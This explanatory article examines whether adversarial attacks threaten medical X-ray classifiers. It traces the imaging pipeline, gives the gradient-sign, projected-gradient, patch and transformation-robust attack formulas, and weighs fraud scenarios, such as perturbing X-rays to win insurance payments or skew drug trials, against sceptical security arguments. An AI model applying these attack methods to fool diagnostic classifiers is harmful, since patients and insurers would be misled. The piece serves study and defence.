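# Are adversarial attacks on image classifiers a real threat to medical X-ray imaging?

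## How an X-ray reaches a classifier, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a label, or a probability for each of several labels. Most classifiers in radiology are neural networks, which have millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers match a large set of labelled examples. Hospitals use classifiers to flag findings such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues (2024), in *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, counted more than 200 commercial AI applications for radiology with the European CE mark by December 2023.

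An adversarial attack makes small, calculated changes to an image so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a well-known paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's label for a photograph by moving its pixel values by about one step on a scale of 256, too little for a person to notice. People disagree about whether such attacks threaten medical X-ray imaging, and much of the disagreement is about how hospitals make the images. Trained staff take them with fixed equipment, positioning and exposure (controlled capture). Some people see this control as a reason to set the problem aside. Others think it makes an attack easier, because the altered image does not have to work under different angles or lighting. Which view is right depends on where in the process the control ends.

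### From the patient to the screen

For a routine chest X-ray, the patient stands and takes a full breath. The *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography*, a US guideline from the American College of Radiology, calls for a posteroanterior view, in which the beam enters through the back, and a side view. For an adult's posteroanterior view, the X-ray source should be at least 72 inches (about 1.8 metres) from the detector, the tube voltage between 120 and 150 kilovolts, and the exposure no longer than 40 milliseconds. A grid in front of the detector absorbs scattered rays. The shoulder blades and arms should be clear of the lungs, and the spine should be centred between the collarbones. A technologist or physician then checks the image and repeats the X-ray if the quality is poor.

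Many units also have an automatic exposure control, which regulates the dose by ending the exposure once the detector has received a preset amount of radiation.

For patients who cannot stand, staff instead take an anteroposterior view, with the beam entering from the front and the patient sitting or lying down, sometimes at a distance of 40 inches and often with a portable machine. These views can make up most of a hospital's chest X-rays. When Jorg and colleagues drew 60 chest X-rays at random from the database of the university hospital in Mainz, all 60 were anteroposterior and 48% came from intensive care. So "fixed positioning" covers a few different protocols, and the sickest patients tend to be imaged under the looser ones.

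The detector turns X-ray energy into electric charge, and a converter turns the charge from each detector element into a whole number. Computed radiography, a variant, stores the pattern in a phosphor plate that a laser then reads out. Software then processes the image in two rounds, which the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM–SPR Practice Parameter for Digital Radiography* describes. The first round corrects the hardware's faults by filling in dead pixels, evening out differences in sensitivity and subtracting the signal that the detector gives in the dark. Most systems then take the logarithm of the values. The result is a "For Processing" image, which few radiologists look at. In the second round, the software finds the range of values that belong to anatomy, stretches the contrast across that range, sharpens edges and suppresses noise. This produces the "For Presentation"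 image, the familiar grey picture.

The manufacturer controls the second round of processing. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* notes that quality control for this round usually happens at the manufacturer too, where the user has no access to it. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports that mammography software versions and settings also change over the years, so old and new images from one clinic may have been processed differently.

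Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic image quality evaluation in digital radiography using for‐processing and for‐presentation images*, measured how much processing affects image quality scores. They X-rayed a plastic and metal test object on a unit that saves both the raw and the processed image from every exposure. Over five repeats at identical settings, the exposure varied by less than 1%, and no quality score varied by more than 6%. They then kept the tube voltage and exposure control constant and changed only the examination protocol (chest, ribs, pelvis and so on), which selects the processing. Among the raw images, the highest score on any measure was at most 1.09 times the lowest. Among the processed images, the ratio reached 3.6 on a measure of sharpness. The study used only one machine and one test object, but it suggests that controlling how an X-ray is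 taken keeps the exposure far more consistent than the pixel values in the finished image.

The image leaves the machine as a file in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. The file contains the pixel values and a header, which gives the patient's name and number, the date, the body part and, where a site follows the College's advice, the voltage, exposure time and processing algorithm. The file travels over the hospital network, sometimes wirelessly, to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and distributes images.

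In Mainz, the PACS automatically forwards each chest X-ray to a commercial classifier. Other hospitals run the classifier on a local server or rent it as a cloud service. They need routing software to pick out the right images, and DICOM headers alone are often too incomplete for this, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies.

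Software shrinks the X-ray image before the network classifies it. A detector with pixels a tenth of a millimetre across, such as the one Tsalafoutas and colleagues used, produces images thousands of pixels on each side, whereas many networks accept images with 224. *An Intelligent Sensor Based Decision Support System for Diagnosing Pulmonary Ailment* describes a common method, which is to convert the DICOM file to PNG, an ordinary image format, and reduce it to 224 × 224 pixels with three channels, a legacy of networks built for colour photographs. The software also rescales the intensities, for example so that black is 0 and white is 1. The network then computes a score for each finding and turns it into a probability. The classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) had 18 such outputs, since one chest can show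 several diseases at once.

Radiologists receive the classifier's output in different forms at different sites. The Mainz system returns a marked copy of the X-ray and a structured list of findings about five minutes after the examination. Software enters the list into a draft report, and the radiologist confirms, changes or rejects each item before the report goes to other doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes how some hospitals use such output to reorder the queue of unread images, so the classifier has an effect before any radiologist opens the image.

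Controlled capture covers the patient's position, the distance, the voltage and the dose, and regular calibration keeps the detector's raw values steady. Every step from the manufacturer's processing onwards is software working on stored numbers. Careful positioning of the patient does not stop someone from changing those numbers later.

### Calculating a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a classifier give a wrong answer. If $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and $\delta$ is the list of changes to those values, the classifier receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, up or down. A budget is hard to interpret without the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 is about 5 of the 256 grey levels in an 8-bit image, or 82 of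 the 4,096 in a 12-bit one.

The standard way to find $\delta$ reuses the machinery of training. Training needs a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with correct label $y$. To train the network, developers hold the images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, with what they named the fast gradient sign method:

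$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The function $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction, +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attack ignores the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each pixel separately, so moving a less influential pixel by less than the limit gains nothing. Finally, the attacker clips any value outside the valid range, such as one below black, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes in its review of the method.

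A made-up linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score $s$, and outputs $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of disease. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02.

An attacker who wants a lower score darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one, by 0.02 in every case. All the changes push the same way, and together they shift the score by

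$$50{,}176 \times 0.001 \times 0.02 \approx 1.0.$$

Now change every pixel by the same 0.02 but choose the signs at random. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{50{,}176} \times 0.001 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0045,$$

which is 224 times smaller. Suppose a diseased patient's image has a score of +0.8, a probability of 0.69. The aligned changes take it to −0.2, a probability of 0.45, and with a threshold at one half the classifier no longer reports the disease. The random changes leave the probability at 0.69.

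Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this point. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels if the weights keep their average size as images get larger, which training does not guarantee. For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget does more damage than the one-step attack. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though at a budget of 0.25, more than ten times the budget in the example.

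Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim on networks whose output is linear within small regions of the space of images and changes slope at the borders between them. If the explanation held, an image and its gradient-sign version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. The attack still works, but its success does not show that the networks are nearly linear.

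The bends matter to an attacker because a gradient calculated at the original image becomes a worse guide with distance from it. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this iterated form, projected gradient descent, the usual test of a classifier's resistance:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

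Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally smaller than $\varepsilon$. The set $S$ contains the allowed perturbations, in this case all those within the budget. After each step, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. With one step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, the formula reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

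To test how good the result is, Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images but at very similar values of the loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that other methods relying on gradients alone would not do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs, but the method is now commonly used to test X-ray classifiers too. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, ran it on a chest X-ray classifier with 20 steps and the same budget of 0.02. Ghamizi and colleagues tried 1 to 50 steps and budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The smallest of these budgets is half a grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the file in that format could round the perturbation away.

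An adversarial patch works differently. It is a visible pattern, confined to part of the image, that pushes a classifier towards a chosen answer on many images. The limit is on the area it covers, and inside that area the pixels may take any value. To design one, the attacker searches for the pattern $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, X, l, T))\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer the attacker wants and $A$ pastes the pattern onto image $X$ at location $l$ after a rotation and rescaling $T$. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, runs over many images, locations and transformations. This is why one patch can serve for an X-ray that nobody has taken yet, whereas the gradient formulas start from a particular finished image.

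### What the attacker knows, and how researchers score the damage

Both gradient formulas contain the network's weights, $\theta$, so an attacker needs the weights to evaluate them. An attack made with full knowledge of the target is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, but may send the target many images and learn from its outputs, or may train a substitute model, calculate the perturbation on that, and hope that it also works on the target. When a perturbation calculated on one model succeeds against another, this is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks of different designs, trained on different samples of data, frequently misclassify the same altered images.

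Papers disagree about what counts as a black-box attack. Finlayson and colleagues used the term for attacks calculated on a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. Ghamizi and colleagues classify the same experiment as "graybox", meaning that the attacker knows something about the target, such as its training data, and reserve "blackbox" for attackers who know nothing about it. A success rate for a black-box attack therefore needs to be reported with a description of the substitute model used to calculate the attack.

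An attacker's knowledge is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. For example, an attacker might want a pneumothorax to go unreported, have a copy of the classifier, be able to write to the folder from which it reads images, and keep every change within 0.02. Without access to the folder, the attack would fail even if a perturbation that small could change the classifier's output.

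Researchers measure an attack's effect by comparing the classifier's accuracy, or its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), before and after the attack. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. An attack can lower it well below 0.5, and to 0 if every healthy case ends up ranked above every diseased one. To do this, the attacker must know each image's correct label and lower the scores of diseased images while raising those of healthy ones. An attacker who wants a single false answer, or false answers in only one direction, would never produce such a low AUROC, so it is best read as a measure of how far the scores can move.

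### Perturbed, falsified and degraded images

An adversarial perturbation alters an image only to change a classifier's score. It leaves the medical content intact, so a radiologist can still see a collapsed lung.

A falsified image is one in which someone has invented, added or removed visible medical content, for example by painting a tumour into a healthy lung. A classifier that reports the painted tumour is working correctly, and a radiologist may well report it too. Swapping in another patient's genuine X-ray is a related fraud, in which only the name is false. Finlayson and colleagues observe that X-rays can identify patients much as fingerprints do, so comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones could expose a swap. A perturbed X-ray keeps those identifying features and would pass the same check.

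A degraded image has lost information through blur, noise, low dose or compression, with no attacker involved. When Tsalafoutas and colleagues cut the exposure to 18% of the automatic setting, the calculated detectability of a detail 0.3 millimetres across fell by about half in the processed image. The loss is not always obvious, because processing can give images similar brightness and contrast over a wide range of exposures. For that reason, the American College of Radiology calls an image's appearance a poor indicator of whether the exposure was right.

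Noise and an adversarial perturbation may change each pixel by the same amount, which is one reason people confuse degraded images with perturbed ones, but resistance to one does not bring resistance to the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random noise of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network trained without noise. Training on gradient-sign images lowered the rate to 17.9%. Good results on noisy bedside X-rays are therefore weak evidence that a classifier would withstand an attack. The argument that random signs cancel applies only to noise, however. Blur and compression change neighbouring pixels systematically, and the linear example does not rule out that they shift a score steadily in one direction.

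## Three views of the threat

Writers on adversarial attacks in medicine fall into roughly three camps. Some expect criminals to use the attacks, because a false diagnosis can be worth a lot of money and hospital software is slow to change. Others doubt that criminals would bother when cruder methods work. A third camp uses perturbations to test classifiers, and would do so even if nobody attacked one. The first two camps both cite the controlled conditions in which X-rays are taken, but draw opposite conclusions from them.

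### The case that the threat is serious

Finlayson and colleagues, a group from Harvard and MIT, argued that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues returned to the argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science* in March 2019. They wrote in *Science* that no such attacks had yet come to light in health care, but they argued that both the motive and the opportunity existed.

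The motive for an attack is mostly money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. US insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes that record each diagnosis and treatment. Some providers "upcode" by submitting codes for more expensive services than they performed. Insurers use software to catch them, and often demand a test result as proof of the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that insurers would also require a classifier's confirmation before paying for some treatments. Anyone who could change the classifier's output could then affect whether the insurer pays.

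Their main example comes from dermatology. A Florida court sentenced a dermatologist to 22 years in prison after he performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose an insurer tried to prevent this by running every photograph of a mole through a classifier and paying for surgery only when the classifier confirmed the need. A dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation to each photograph and still get paid for unnecessary surgery.

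The radiology version works the same way. A positive chest X-ray often justifies a CT or MRI scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which bring in more money than the X-ray. If an insurer relied on a classifier to confirm the finding, a dishonest clinic could perturb a healthy patient's X-ray, get the confirmation and bill for the procedures that follow.

Finlayson and colleagues also described a possible fraud in drug trials. Researchers often judge a cancer drug partly by measuring tumours on chest scans, usually CT. The US Food and Drug Administration might one day require a neural network to measure them, so that every trial uses the same standard. A company could then perturb its scans to get a good result, and could even publish them afterwards, since readers would see nothing wrong. In their *Science* article, the group add that the company could perturb only the scans taken after treatment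 began. According to a study they cite, the median revenue from a cancer drug was $1.67 billion four years after approval.

Insurers have a motive too, which is to make sick patients look healthy. If government rules required an insurer to cover surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the insurer could perturb the images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualified. Some attackers might mean well. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller. She types phrases into the record that she knows will get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

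Several features of medicine give attackers an opportunity. One is that specialists often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker who perturbs only borderline images is unlikely to be caught by a human audit. If the classifier labels a doubtful shadow a tumour, an expert checking the image may not be able to say that the label is wrong. These borderline cases are also where a classifier would be most useful.

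Most of the successful medical classifiers the group surveyed came from a small set of networks that developers had trained on everyday photographs and then adjusted for the medical task. An attacker without a copy of the target could train a similar network and hope that images designed to fool it would also fool the target. Developers also tend to publish their designs to win approval, which makes a similar network easier to build.

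Hospitals are slow to update their software. In 2013 most US hospitals were still using disease codes from 1978, although the replacement had come out in 1990, and the change cost large health centres up to $20 million each. A known weakness in a classifier might also go unfixed for years. Record systems from different vendors also have no shared method for checking that a file is unaltered.

A fraudster could avoid the mathematics by submitting a genuine X-ray from a patient who has the disease. The group points out that an insurer could compare the X-ray with the named patient's earlier ones. The insurer could also search its archive for other images of the same body and find that twenty claims used X-rays of one sick patient. A perturbed X-ray passes both checks. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to start by swapping images, and perturbations to become worth the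 trouble once insurers learned to detect the swaps.

Finlayson and colleagues saw controlled capture, the last item on the list, as an advantage for the attacker, because the perturbation does not have to work despite the changes in light and angle that affect images from a self-driving car's camera.

In all these scenarios, one party supplies the image and profits from a particular answer, while another relies on the classifier. Many hospitals use classifiers differently. When software drafts a report for the hospital's own radiologist, as in Mainz, the hospital would gain nothing by fooling it, so the attacker would have to be an outsider or a disgruntled employee. The argument from money therefore depends heavily on a forecast that insurers and regulators will come to rely on classifiers.

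### The case that the threat is slight

The fullest statements of the opposite view come from computer security, and the medical version has to be pieced together. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) was written by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. They reviewed a large number of papers on defences against perturbations and found that well over fifty assumed the same rules: the attacker receives a random image, may change it only within a small limit, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong.

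Gilmer and colleagues looked for real criminals who would need an altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing case. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to match. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

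They made a similar point about cheques. Other researchers had suggested that a criminal could perturb a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. But the bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller saw that the written amount was different, so an ordinary forgery, which also fools the teller, might work better.

In a hospital, an intruder who can write to the files could delete an X-ray, put it under another patient's name or change the wording of a report. They could also paint in a tumour, which might fool both the radiologist and the classifier. An attacker without file access has to interfere before the exposure, when a technologist is positioning the patient and will repeat the X-ray if something looks wrong. Even a successful perturbation doesn't visibly change the anatomy in the image, so a radiologist who looks at it can overrule the classifier.

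These arguments are convincing when the attacker is a vandal or a blackmailer, but less so for the frauds that Finlayson and colleagues described. A clinic that wants payment for a CT scan gains nothing by deleting the X-ray. The clinic's own radiologist may be part of the fraud, much as the viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side. The comparison with cheques also fails for borderline images, because an auditor often cannot be as certain about a faint shadow on a lung as a teller is about the amount on a cheque.

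Gilmer and colleagues seem to be right that the fraudster does not need an indistinguishable change, though. An auditor who has only the submitted X-ray cannot compare it with the original, so a slightly grainy picture would pass as long as it looked plausible. If someone has kept the original, a computer can find a difference of a single grey level. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues proposed detecting changes by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, when the X-ray is taken. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. The perturbation budget that researchers usually report is therefore a poor guide to whether the fraudster would be caught.

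Gilmer and colleagues also described the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. The chest X-ray classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked misclassified about 5% of unaltered images, so a clinic that submits thousands of X-rays would get some false positives without altering any of them. Many defences against perturbations increase this ordinary error rate, and so make the simplest attack easier.

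Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that a security engineer should care more about how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it on other models than about the number of errors. This seems right for billing fraud, because a working perturbation lets the clinic choose which patient gets a false positive instead of waiting for one on a random patient.

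Whether a defence is worth having then depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an undefended classifier has an error rate of $e_u$ on ordinary images and $a_u$ on attacked ones, and a defended classifier has rates of $e_d$ and $a_d$. If attackers alter a share $p$ of all images, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

$$p > \frac{e_d - e_u}{(e_d - e_u) + (a_u - a_d)}.$$

For example, suppose a defence raises ordinary errors from 5% to 8% and cuts errors on attacked images from 100% to 50%. It then reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%, of the images. In a graph that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced for a published defence, the break-even share was 7.1%. It is hard to imagine attacks on 7% of a hospital's X-rays. An insurer might reach a different conclusion, because a dishonest clinic could alter every image it submits, and because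 a wrongly paid claim and a missed pneumothorax are not equally bad.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the broader claim stated in its title. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) similarly objects that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a larger system. In a hospital, that system also includes the PACS, the routing software and usually a radiologist.

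*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the argument for software that detects intruders on computer networks. Real attackers have no access to the model's gradients in such systems, which are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. Network traffic measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely.

Only part of this applies to X-rays. An outsider would usually not have access to the classifier's gradients, but a clinic that submits claims all year sees many of its outputs. Pixels are also much easier to change than network traffic, since an image file remains valid whatever their values. The lack of known cases is some evidence that the threat is slight, but that evidence is weaker because a successful perturbation is hard to notice.

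### The dispute over road signs

Finlayson and colleagues took their contrast with self-driving cars from a debate that began in July 2017. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a moving car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles. If a perturbation works from only some of them, the car will recognize the sign in most of its video frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will identify it correctly.

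To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car and perturbed the pictures with three methods. They targeted a traffic-sign classifier and a detector, which is a network that locates objects in a scene. They let the fast gradient sign method change each pixel by up to 51 out of 255 grey levels, a very large amount, to give the attack the best chance of succeeding. Then they printed the perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

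Lu and colleagues measured the "destruction rate", the share of perturbations that fooled the network as digital files but no longer fooled it after printing and photographing. For an iterated attack on the detector, the rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. But the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the 86% figure is based on a minority of them. The fast gradient sign attack on the classifier showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 70% close up and 22% further away. Lu and colleagues attributed this to that perturbation's coarser texture, which a camera could still pick up from a distance. This supports their claim that each perturbation works best over a limited range, though not necessarily the closest one.

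Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one drive, it labelled a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and was right in all the others. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

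The answer came within about a week. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) agreed that ordinary perturbations fail when the view changes. In its example, a perturbation that made a network label a cat as a desktop computer was sensitive to a zoom of only 1.002. But the post also presented images that fooled a network across many scales and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general method, which they named expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that maximizes

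$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y}\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

The first term is the same kind of average as in the adversarial patch formula, taken here over transformations $t$, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, which the attacker draws at random from a chosen collection $T$. The second term penalizes visible change, where $d$ measures the difference between two images and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

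Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in this way and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, shift, rescaling, brightness and noise. On average the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface patterns and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and labelled it correctly in 10.

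By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had built physical objects that fooled detectors, though only with large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The argument about road signs continues, and Yan and Yin still called adversarial examples a huge risk in 2025 (*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*).

An attack can still work when the view changes, but Athalye and colleagues found that it generally needs a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations. If the range is wide enough, no perturbation will work. Resisting rotations of up to 30° takes less change to the image than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In their computer simulations, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for three-dimensional objects than for flat photographs, although the two experiments also differed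 in other ways.

### Two claims about controlled capture

Saying that X-rays are taken in "controlled conditions" can mean two things. One is that trained staff handle the patient and the equipment, so an attacker has few chances to interfere before the exposure. The other is that X-rays vary little, so once an attacker has added a perturbation, there is less to disrupt it. The first would make an attack harder and the second would make it easier. Both can be true, and how much each matters depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the exposure.

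If the attacker changes the image file after the exposure, the first claim is irrelevant. The attacker also has a great advantage over someone who paints a road sign, because the perturbation reaches the classifier without passing through a camera. If $T$ contains only the identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged, the formula of Athalye and colleagues reduces to an ordinary attack on a single image.

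The software usually still has to convert and shrink the image. A perturbation that fails under a zoom of 1.002 could easily fail during these steps. But the software applies the same steps to every image, so an attacker who knows them can treat them as one fixed transformation when calculating the perturbation. This is unnecessary if the attacker can alter the image after it has been shrunk.

Finlayson and colleagues were right that the attacker does not have to worry about light and angle, but in an attack on a finished file, this advantage comes mainly from access to the file. The standardized positioning of X-rays contributes little. Someone who could alter a car's photograph of a stop sign after it was taken would have the same advantage, whatever the angle, because they would calculate the perturbation for that particular photograph.

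Uniformity matters more when the attacker prepares a pattern before the image is taken. Staff might notice a strange object on the patient or the detector, but a pattern that escaped notice would have to work for only a narrow range of positions and exposures. Finlayson and colleagues suggested an attack of this kind for eye photographs, in which an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch to the lens of his own camera. Controls that keep outsiders away would not stop him, because he is the trained member of staff.

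X-rays are not perfectly uniform either, since bedside and standing views differ and processing settings vary. A pattern prepared for one hospital's settings might have a different effect under another's. Uniformity could also help the defender, and Finlayson and colleagues suggested that standardized capture makes defences designed specifically for medical images a promising line of research.

### Perturbations as a test of reliability

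A developer who thinks attacks on hospitals are far-fetched may still want to know how a classifier responds to perturbations. Developers normally test a classifier on images kept out of training, but these usually come from the same source as the training images and may contain few difficult cases. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues proposed using perturbed images as an additional test. They accepted that such images "may not occur in naturally acquired data", but reasoned that a search for failures can find weak points that ordinary test images miss, at much less cost than collecting and labelling a more varied set.

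They trained three networks to sort photographs of skin lesions into ten classes and three to outline structures in brain MRI scans. They tested each network with perturbations calculated on separately trained models. For comparison, they added random noise to the same images, matching the noisy and perturbed versions so that both were equally similar to the originals by a standard measure. The scores below are accuracy for the skin networks and Dice overlap for the brain networks. Dice overlap is 1 when the network's outline of a structure matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

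| Network | Unaltered images | Random noise | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: Inception V3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Skin: Inception V4 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Skin: MobileNet | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Brain: SegNet | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Brain: U-Net | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Brain: DenseNet | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Paschali and colleagues drew attention to networks that perform equally well on unaltered images but not under attack. Inception V4 and MobileNet are almost level on unaltered images, as are U-Net and DenseNet. Under attack, Inception V4 clearly outperforms MobileNet, and DenseNet clearly outperforms U-Net. A developer who looked only at the results on unaltered images would have had no reason to prefer Inception V4 or DenseNet.

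The noise column weakens the argument somewhat, because random noise also separates both pairs, and in the same direction. The gap between the two skin networks is even wider with noise than with perturbations, so a developer could have found the better one without an attack. The perturbations do add information in other comparisons. U-Net is well ahead of SegNet on noisy scans but slightly behind it on perturbed ones. However, the brain test used only 27 scans, with just a fifth of them held back for testing, and none of the images were X-rays.

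The experiment also did not check whether the networks that did best under attack would do best in a new hospital, and the test's usefulness depends on that link. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead tested whether a network's certified resistance to perturbations, meaning resistance with a mathematical guarantee, carried over to images from a hospital it had not seen. Using CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, it found that only some of the resistance carried over.

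Finlayson and colleagues, who take attacks most seriously, argue that a classifier can be excellent in everyday use and still be open to manipulation. They don't think a successful perturbation shows that a classifier is unreliable, because, they wrote in *Science*, such a perturbation would almost never arise by chance. This fits the linear example, where random signs hardly moved the score.

Gilmer and colleagues suspected a closer connection. They cite earlier work by some of the same authors on artificial, high-dimensional data. In that setting, if a classifier makes any ordinary errors, small perturbations can turn correct answers into wrong ones. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier made fewer than one per 100 million ordinary inputs, and the only way to resist perturbations was to make fewer ordinary errors. Nobody had proved an equally tight relationship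 for real images. If something like it held for X-rays, work on ordinary reliability and on security would largely be the same.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between the first two camps is about access. The frauds need someone who can change an image before the classifier receives it and who has a reason to want a particular answer. If only the manufacturer's software handles the image between capture and the classifier, or if the classifier's owner checks every file against a hash made at capture, the fraudster has to tamper before the exposure, where controlled capture is strongest. If a clinic can export an X-ray, edit it and upload it to an insurer, controlled capture gives no protection.

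They also disagree about how much skill an attack takes. A perturbation that works only with the target's exact weights, and fails once the software shrinks the image, is of little use to a criminal. One that works on different hospitals' classifiers would be much more attractive, especially if someone sold it as a program that needs no expertise.

The third view depends on whether a classifier that is weak against perturbations also tends to fail on images from another scanner or another group of patients. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, a hospital can learn little from a perturbation test beyond how secure the classifier is.

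People who think the threat is slight also rely on the radiologist to look at the unchanged anatomy and trust their own reading over the classifier's. Finlayson and colleagues were writing partly about systems that work without a doctor, but they thought an attacker could manipulate a system with a doctor too.

Experiments can help with all of these questions, but they cannot show whether insurers and regulators will accept a classifier's output as proof, or how difficult the simpler frauds will become. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues were unsure how soon to act. Early rules might guard against the wrong attacks and hold back useful software, while later rules would have to be fitted to systems that are slow and expensive for hospitals to change.

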